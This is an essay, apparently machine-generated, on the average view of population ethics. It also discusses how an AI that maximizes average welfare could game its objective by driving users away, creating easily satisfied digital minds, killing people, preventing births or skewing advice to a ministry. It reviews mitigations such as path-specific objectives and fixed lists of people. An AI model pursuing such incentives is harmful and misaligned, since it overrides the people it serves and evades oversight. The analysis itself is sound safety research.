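The total view favours the billion in every row, but someone who holds the average view could favour a small population or a vast one, depending on which other lives she includes in the average.

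By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, a background of about 668,000 lives at 5 is enough to change the answer and make the billion better. When the background is very large, only its average matters. The billion is better if that average is below about 7.998, and the million is better if it is above.

### How large is the real background?

About 100 billion humans have ever lived, more than ten times as many as are alive now. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 660 million billion past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 500 billion billion. Both estimates are deliberately low, since most wild animals die young.

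Life elsewhere may also add to the background population. The universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humans could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, more than 99% of it is probably beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas consider this much more speculative than their estimate for animals.

The average welfare of the background is harder to estimate. If it consists mainly of small animals with short lives, the average is probably close to zero, and the average view then behaves much like the total view. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilizations, the average could be almost anything.

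Tarsney and Thomas apply this to preventing a catastrophe that would drastically reduce the number of future people. They suppose that 10 billion people are alive, each with a welfare of 1, that 100 million billion people, each with a welfare of 2, will follow if there is no catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The background population has an average welfare of 0. They then ask how much welfare each living person should give up to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion.

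On the average view, the paper's figures imply a sacrifice of about two billionths of each person's welfare if there are no background lives, meaning past or distant ones. With 10 trillion background lives, the sacrifice is about four millionths. With 100 billion billion, it is 2%, almost exactly what the total view recommends. The sacrifice is still small in the middle case because the future people would far outnumber the background, so adding even more of them would hardly raise the average. If future people were going to be worse off than the background average, a large background would instead count against their existence.

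An average near zero also brings back the repugnant conclusion, which the average view was supposed to avoid. With 100 billion background lives at 0, adding a billion people at 0.02 raises the average more than adding a million people at 10. The background average might be slightly negative, if most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas note that adding enough people with bad lives can then be better, on the average view, than adding people with good ones. If the background average is −0.1, for example, adding a billion people at −0.05 is better than adding a million at 10. This is at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion, and it could apply in the real world.

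A positive background average leads to the sadistic conclusion instead. The average view implies both of these kinds of result, each with a different background, while any one critical-level view implies only one of them.

The draft also describes how outsiders could exploit the average view. Suppose everyone in our galaxy accepts it, while the inhabitants of Andromeda accept the total view and want us to act on it too. They could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives whose welfare is close to zero, and send us proof. This addition to the background population would move our decisions towards the total view, even though the Andromedans had neither harmed nor helped us. The trick would have little effect if the existing background population were already much larger than the one they added.

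### Leaving some lives out

A supporter of the average view could try to shrink the background by giving simple animals less weight. If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested, and mice are typical of past mammals, the background is still more than 10 million billion. Tarsney and Thomas also try weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons. That leaves about 10 trillion, still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

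Another option is to count only lives that our actions could still affect, which removes the Egyptians. Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then have reason to improve the average of our own part of the future even if doing so made the world as a whole worse. The restriction also may not remove much of the background. Most decisions hardly change how many wild animals will live in the next century or how well they will fare, so at least a trillion wild mammals would remain in the background.

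Ignoring past lives can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann and Bill both want the highest average among lives that are not yet over. Ann first creates either one person at 0, who will be dead when Bill chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. Bill then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If Ann creates the person at 0, Bill ignores that life and creates the one person at 6. Ann counts both lives, so the average for her is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bill has to count that life too, so he creates the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann therefore chooses the miserable life to change Bill's decision. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, because the average would then be 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bill.

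### Averaging within each year

Grill adds up yearly averages partly so that the lives of ancient Egyptians don't affect whether a birth today makes the world better. He counts each life only in the year it begins, so a child born today is compared only with others born this year.

Tarsney and colleagues reply that people born at the same time can be just as irrelevant. An ancient Mesoamerican could not have known how the Egyptians of her day were doing, and their welfare was as irrelevant to whether she should have a child as it is to whether we should. If animals count, a couple who expect their child to be happy might have reason to avoid a year when billions of cicadas hatch, because the child would raise a smaller group's average by more. Distant aliens create a further difficulty because, according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which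 of two distant births came first. They could therefore disagree about which births belong in the same year, and so about which world is better.

Grill's method also makes the value of the world depend on when people are born. In one of his examples, two people with a welfare of 90 are born in the first year and one person with a welfare of 10 in the second, so the yearly averages add up to 100. If one of the first two is born in the second year instead, the sum rises to 140, though all three lives are just as good as before. Grill accepts this because he thinks it is better for every generation to do fairly well than for one to flourish and another to live badly.

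That defence has some appeal when one generation would otherwise be miserable, but it doesn't explain every case. Suppose 100 people are born in the first year, nobody in the second, and another 100 in the third, all with a welfare level of 100. The yearly averages sum to 200. Delaying one birth from the first year to the second raises the sum to 300. Grill proposes averaging over about 31 years centred on each year, so that a short gap in births no longer counts as zero.

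Tarsney and colleagues say this refinement doesn't affect their objections. In their most serious example, one of three people is born later, and the sum of averages rises even though all three are worse off. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon again, and it gives anyone maximizing the sum a membership incentive to reschedule births. Grill's reason for caring about whole generations can't justify a change that is worse for every person in them.

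Grouping people by relationships that matter morally, instead of by date of birth, wouldn't work either. You may have such a relationship with your parents, and they with theirs, in a chain that leads back to ancient Egypt. No point in the chain divides people into separate groups.

### If nobody else exists

When the average includes many past and distant lives, each person's influence on it is tiny. Tarsney (2021) argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that this gives supporters of the average view a reason to be selfish, because they can't completely rule out solipsism, the hypothesis that only one's own mind is real. If solipsism is true, their own welfare is the whole average, so they can affect the average far more than if other people exist.

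In Tarsney's example, Ava can either give herself one unit of welfare or give 1,000 others 1,000 units each. If there are a billion billion beings, the gift to others raises the average by a trillionth, a million times as much as the gift to herself would. But if Ava is the only being, the gift to herself raises the average by a full unit and the other gift does nothing. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of this, being selfish raises the expected average by about a billionth, a thousand times as much as being generous.

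Tarsney argues that we should leave at least a 10% chance that our basic picture of reality is badly wrong, and that solipsism isn't vastly less plausible than the other known alternatives. That would put the probability of solipsism well above one in a billion. In an informal social media survey of 32 people, the median estimate was 1%.

Ava would still face the problem if she ignored very small probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ beings and a 1% chance that it will contain only 10²⁰. A given improvement raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe, so she should act almost entirely as if the smaller one were real. For the same reason, when the outcome is uncertain, the convergence result applies only if the background is sure to be large, since even a small chance of a tiny background can dominate the decision.

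The philosopher Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing the expected total welfare by the expected number of beings, which stops the small universe from dominating. But Tarsney shows that this rule can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. This can happen, for example, when a fair coin decides the result of each option.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
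| First option | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second option | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second option gives a higher average whichever way the coin lands, yet the rule favours the first.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a reply posted online, instead challenges Ava's probability. It relies on the *self-indication assumption*, that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who might have existed. Suppose God tossed a fair coin and created one civilization on heads and 99 equally large ones on tails. Under this assumption, your existence makes tails 99% likely, because 99 of the 100 possible civilizations would be created on tails.

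Ava's existence is likewise strong evidence against solipsism. Her credence in it falls by a factor of about a billion billion, and being generous becomes about a million times better than being selfish. The result doesn't depend on how many other people there might be, because extra people reduce Ava's influence on the average and the probability of solipsism by the same factor.

The self-indication assumption also has strange results. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with an experiment, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

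A commenter on the reply also points out that the problem returns if Ava has even a little doubt about the self-indication assumption. If she gives a 1% chance to a rival way of reasoning that leaves the probability of solipsism at one in a billion, being selfish is still about ten times better in expectation. She should give to the others only if she is more than 99.9% sure of the assumption.

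## An AI that maximizes average welfare and can decide who exists

Ava and the couple deciding whether to have a child can barely move an average over everyone who ever lives. An AI system that controlled births, medical care or the making of new minds might move it a long way. An *averagist AI* is one whose objective is the average welfare or satisfaction of some population. The case for worrying about one has four premises:

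1. The AI's objective is an average over some population.
2. Its actions affect who belongs to that population.
3. It takes that effect into account when it chooses what to do.
4. Nothing else in its goals or surroundings outweighs the gain.

If all four premises are true, and some possible members would do better than others, the AI will choose its members to raise the average. This follows easily enough, so the disagreement is about whether all four premises are likely to be true of the same system.

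### How an average could get into an AI's goals

One objection is that nobody would give an AI this goal. Few philosophers accept the average view. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says that people in the AI industry who lean utilitarian mostly favour maximizing total welfare, and attacks them for it. A developer who had thought about population ethics would be more likely to choose total welfare.

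But engineers use averages all the time without thinking about population ethics. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 900 of whom would rate it 4.5 out of 5 and 100 of whom would rate it 2. If the 100 leave, the mean rating rises from 4.25 to 4.5. If the engineers instead keep dividing the total by the original 1,000, the score falls to 4.05. Unlike dividing by a fixed number, dividing by a number the AI can influence can change which behaviour scores best.

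Engineers have made this mistake while training language models to reason. In a popular method called GRPO, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, and training makes the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. The method averages over the tokens in each answer, so it divides by the answer's length, which the model controls. A wrong answer of 100 tokens might get a penalty of 0.01 per token, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001 per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. When they divided by a constant instead and removed a second adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter and the model reasoned as well as before.

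They found the same division in five open-source versions of an older method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect it came from an earlier stage of training, in which every block of text has the same length and dividing by that length does no harm. The size of the effect is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it matters little in GRPO, where rewards and penalties roughly balance, but more in a newer method called GSPO. Tokens aren't people, but the example shows that an average can affect what models learn even if nobody chose it deliberately.

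A model trained to maximize an average may not end up valuing that average. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that larger language models have more coherent preferences. But GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued a Nigerian life about 20 times as much as an American one, according to Pirate Wires, which doesn't fit a plain average of everyone's welfare. Models also differ from one another. The Decoder describes a test of 100 ethical dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked.

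*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that language models strongly reject harming some people to benefit others, but strongly endorse caring about everyone impartially. Their rejection of harm is reassuring about whether they would kill people to raise average welfare, but less so about whether they would prevent births, because declining to create someone doesn't harm anyone in the ordinary sense.

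Some models don't follow a simple objective even when told to. Opper, an AI company, told several models to maximize only total happiness and asked them to choose between 10 billion people and 100 trillion whose lives were only slightly good. Kimi K2.6 chose the 100 trillion because their total happiness was higher. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose the 10 billion, and Kimi objected that Sonar had rewritten the question. These answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and a model with real power might not do what it says in a test.

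A very capable general-purpose AI therefore seems unlikely to have a single averaged objective. A narrow system that tunes a health service or a companion app to a satisfaction score is much more likely to have one, but it has little control over who exists. The argument is most worrying if people give such a system much wider powers without changing its objective.

### From incentive to action

An app can already influence who its users are. AI systems would have much more influence over who exists if they could create *digital minds*, computer systems capable of subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Experts in digital minds may be more likely than others to believe in them, but the possibility is hard to dismiss.

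*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) gives a test for whether an AI could gain by controlling something. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the AI's score. For an averagist AI, such a path runs from its decision, through who belongs to the population, to average welfare.

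A path only makes the incentive possible, and the AI may not act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes between an AI that would benefit from controlling something and one that acts to get that benefit. An AI might recommend longer working hours and so cause fewer births, without having chosen the hours for that purpose. To act on the incentive, the AI must also discover it, either through training, as some of the simulated recommenders did, or by working it out for itself.

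Law and oversight would do a lot to stop an AI from killing people, but less to stop subtler ways of changing who is counted. No law requires a dissatisfied customer to keep using an app or a couple to have a child. Overseers may also be slow to worry because the average they watch is going up. There may be few relevant laws for digital minds. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* argues that existing institutions are ill-suited to them because those institutions were designed for humans.

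### Users, the living and everyone who ever lives

What an averagist AI would do depends on whom it averages over. If it averages over current users, it can raise the average without killing anyone, by serving unhappy users so badly that they leave. If digital minds could open accounts, it could also create users. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once. The AI could raise its users' average satisfaction by making a million such minds and pressing the button.

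The second possibility is to average welfare over the living. Suppose there are 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 10 a year, and the AI can create digital minds that each have a welfare of 1,000 a year.

| Who is alive | Average over the living |
|---|---|
| 10 billion people | 10 |
| 10 billion people and 1 billion digital minds | 100 |
| 10 billion people and 100 billion digital minds | 910 |
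| 100 billion digital minds | 1,000 |
| One digital mind | 1,000 |

The AI can achieve most of the possible increase in average welfare by creating digital minds and leaving people alone. Once there are 100 billion digital minds, killing all the people raises the average by only another 10%, so a modest penalty for killing might be enough to prevent it. The AI is more dangerous to people if it can make only a few digital minds, because people then keep the average close to 10 and removing them would raise it enormously.

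Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which digital minds might get far more welfare than people do from the same resources. They might cost less to support, or think thousands of times faster and so experience thousands of years in one. Engineers might also give them more pleasure than human brains can produce. People evolved to feel pain in proportion to threats to their survival, and a fire can do more harm in a few seconds than any meal can do good, so our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as those pains. All of this is speculative and assumes that computers can have welfare, but the argument needs only one of these ways to work.

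When the AI averages over all lives, it no longer gains by simply removing Dan. It also doesn't gain by replacing him with another human, because no ordinary human life is good enough to make up for his early death. But it can gain a lot by replacing him with a digital mind. A digital mind that got 10 units in each of 1,000 subjective years would have 10,000 units, and killing Dan to make room for it would raise the average from 768 to 1,585.

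The AI can also raise the average by preventing human births. Suppose 100 billion people have ever lived, with an average lifetime welfare of 500. A child who will have 800 raises that average. If the AI then creates 100 billion digital minds with 50,000 each, the average becomes 25,250, and the same child would lower it. The AI might treat everyone already alive very well while quietly discouraging them from having children. A large enough population of past animals or distant aliens would hold the average down, so that the child would still raise it. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, the average view behaves like a critical-level view.

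The AI would also need a rule for counting minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a digital mind might be a new person or the same person running twice. An AI can raise the average over the living by copying the happiest mind if copies count separately, or by making slightly different versions of it if they don't.

### A person never created has no untreated outcome

A patient the surgeon refuses still exists at first. An auditor can find out whether he lived, and a funder can count him in the surgeon's results, but nobody can follow up on a person who was never created.

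Nobody can measure the benefit of creating someone, because there is no untreated outcome to subtract. An evaluator could choose a number for that outcome. If she chooses zero, adding up the benefits of creating people gives the total view, and if she chooses 2, it gives a view with a critical level of 2. But she could never learn from data which number is right, whereas a trial could at least estimate how patients like Q would do without surgery.

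Risk adjustment can also give the AI bad incentives. Suppose evaluators predict each new mind's welfare from its design and score the AI on the difference between actual and predicted welfare. Creating a blissful mind then earns nothing if it turns out exactly as blissful as predicted, so the AI has no reason to favour blissful minds. But the AI earns ten points if it creates a mind with a predicted welfare of −100 and treats it well enough to reach −90, even though that mind still suffers terribly. Unlike a surgeon, the AI also designs those it serves, so it could raise its score by designing minds that are happier than evaluators would predict, much as hospitals raise theirs by exaggerating how ill their patients are.

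A fixed cohort is still possible, but it can include only people who exist before the AI acts.

### Freezing today's list

Suppose we listed the roughly eight billion people alive today and had the AI maximize their average lifetime welfare. It couldn't raise the average by killing someone whose remaining life would be good, because that person would stay on the list with a shorter life. It also wouldn't raise the average by creating a billion blissful minds, unless they were useful to people on the list.

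Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* uses a similar list, but to decide whose wishes count instead of whose welfare. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what "currently existing humans" would want it to do if they knew more, thought faster and had better self-control. The list has to be fixed before anyone can gain by changing it, or someone could kill their opponents to keep them off it.

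Everyone else counts only if people on the list care about them. Shulman and Bostrom note that if we have duties only to existing people, we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. An AI serving only the people on the list might also create billions of suffering digital workers to make those people slightly richer. In 110 years, only a handful of the people on the list might still be alive, and the AI would treat the billions of people born since as tools for keeping the survivors comfortable.

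Basing the objective on people's wishes instead of their welfare reduces this problem, because most people want their grandchildren to have good lives. Animals and digital minds would still depend on human goodwill. Moret proposes extending coherent extrapolated volition to all beings that can feel, which would give them some protection of their own. But if the wishes of future digital minds count as soon as they exist, anyone who can create such minds can influence the outcome by creating more of them.

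Updating the list every year would cover new people. It would also bring back the membership incentive for any AI that plans for next year's average, because it could raise that average by influencing who is on next year's list.

### Adding up welfare instead

An AI that maximized total welfare would never gain just by removing someone with a good life. As long as it had plenty of resources, existing people would be safer with it than with an AI that maximized the average welfare of the living. But resources run out, and it would then have a reason to use them for whoever produces the most welfare.

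Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, imagines that the resources supporting one happy person could instead support ten digital beings, each with 100 times as much welfare. Replacing the person with these beings raises both average and total welfare, and so does each further replacement until no people are left. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't prevent this. If each life counts for the square root of its welfare, a person at 10 counts for about 3, while ten beings at 1,000 together count for about 316.

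The next table starts with 100 people at welfare 10 and adds Hong's alternative. The critical level is 5. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether large or small minds would get more welfare from the same resources, and the last two rows are made-up cases based on that question.

| Use of the same resources | Average | Total | Critical-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
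| 1,000 digital beings at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 995,000 |
| One vast mind at 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,995 |
| Ten billion simple minds at 0.001 | 0.001 | 10,000,000 | about −50 billion |

Maximizing average welfare favours the vast mind, maximizing total welfare favours the simple minds, and the critical-level view favours Hong's digital beings, so none of the three favours the people. Raising the critical level wouldn't help. Hong notes that if it were far above the welfare of even the happiest digital beings, extinction would be the best outcome on this view, because every life would count as a loss.

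Hong finds that only strict *person-affecting* views avoid favoring the replacement of humanity, because on these views an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Even on these views, the two worlds can't be compared, so replacing humanity would not be worse. Hong therefore proposes giving weight to the welfare of groups as well as individuals, so that a world without humans would be worse than one that humans share with digital beings. An AI with this objective would need a rule for sorting beings into groups, and if it could influence the sorting, it would have a new way to raise its score.

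Armstrong offers another alternative as an illustration, without endorsing it. The formula ranks everyone who ever lives from worst off to best off, multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks with each place, and adds up the results to get a score. If the weight falls by 1% with each place, a blissful being with 1,000 people ahead of it adds only about 0.004% of its welfare to the score, so making billions of them adds little. Killing someone whose remaining life would be good lowers the score unless it frees resources for something better. But the formula can still discourage births. Adding a person with a welfare of 1 to a world with one person at 1,000 lowers the score from 990 to about 981, because the newcomer pushes the happier person back a place.

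Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital beings get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital beings everything. Humans might also find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. The AI Frontiers commentary objects that people who favour this split would still choose AIs over humans if they had to choose. That is true of someone who cares only about the total, but Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise partly because we might be wrong about morality. The compromise can't come from the objective itself, because an AI that strictly maximized a total would give the digital beings the last 0.01% as well.

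### Ignoring the effect on who exists

Another approach keeps the average but stops the AI from gaining by changing who is counted in it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an AI to ignore any gain that comes through a *delicate* part of the world, their term for a part the AI shouldn't use as a tool.

In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Their method scores each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the AI did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the AI takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the AI notices and takes the short way.

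They also tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built. It slowed the change in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But they protected only tastes and let the mix of users change freely, since they thought it was fine for a site to win loyalty through good service. So the experiment didn't test whether the method can remove a membership incentive, though in principle designers could treat the mix of users as delicate too.

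If the company behind the dictation app scores each setting on the users it has now, it no longer gains by driving B speakers away. But if it repeats this every month with whichever users are left, this is the same as ordinary retraining, and most B speakers still leave. To prevent that, the company would have to score each setting on the users it would have had under some default, such as a setting of 0.5, which keeps B speakers at 40%.

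For an AI that affects births, the default would have to be the people who would have existed if the AI had done nothing. Nobody can list these people, because almost anything an AI does will change when people meet and conceive, and so which children are born. Designers could use expected numbers of births instead of particular people, but they would have to get those numbers from a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't measure effects that play out over several steps.

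Removing an incentive is also different from forbidding the behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues stress. On the simulated news site, even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. Suppose an AI is planning a factory whose pollution would prevent 1,000 births. If it scores the plan as if those children would be born anyway, the lost births don't lower the score, and it has no reason to look for a cleaner design. The method is safe only if the AI's unintended effects are harmless. That assumption may be reasonable for a dictation app, but it is dangerous for an AI with power over who exists.

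### Leaving the decision to people

People could instead keep decisions about who exists for themselves. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that advanced AI shouldn't have a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score, because every ranking of populations has some very unwelcome implication. An AI that maximized such a ranking might seek out the cases where the ranking goes wrong, but people can stop when a conclusion looks terrible, even if they can't say which premise is mistaken.

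Human institutions would need new rules. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms wouldn't always be appropriate for digital minds. In their earlier paper, they ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Governments would probably limit births, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put up money for each child's needs. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom think similar limits on digital minds could be fair if we would accept them for ourselves.

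However, institutions have their own incentives to change who belongs to them. A government that wants high income per resident has a reason to turn away poor migrants who would benefit from coming. A company that runs digital minds might, much like an averagist AI, delete older ones and replace them with more productive versions. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to encourage this.

Putting people in charge also doesn't stop the AI from influencing its score. An AI that advises a health ministry can influence the ministry's decisions, and through them who is born. If a higher average still improves its score, it has a reason to tell the ministry about the costs of large families and leave out the benefits. Human control would work better if the AI's score covered only a fixed list of existing people, with firm rules against killing anyone or creating minds that suffer. Different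 people, whose pay doesn't depend on an average, could then decide which new minds to create. They would probably turn down some lives that would have been very happy, which is a serious loss on the total view. But they could change their minds later, whereas an AI's replacement of humanity would be permanent.
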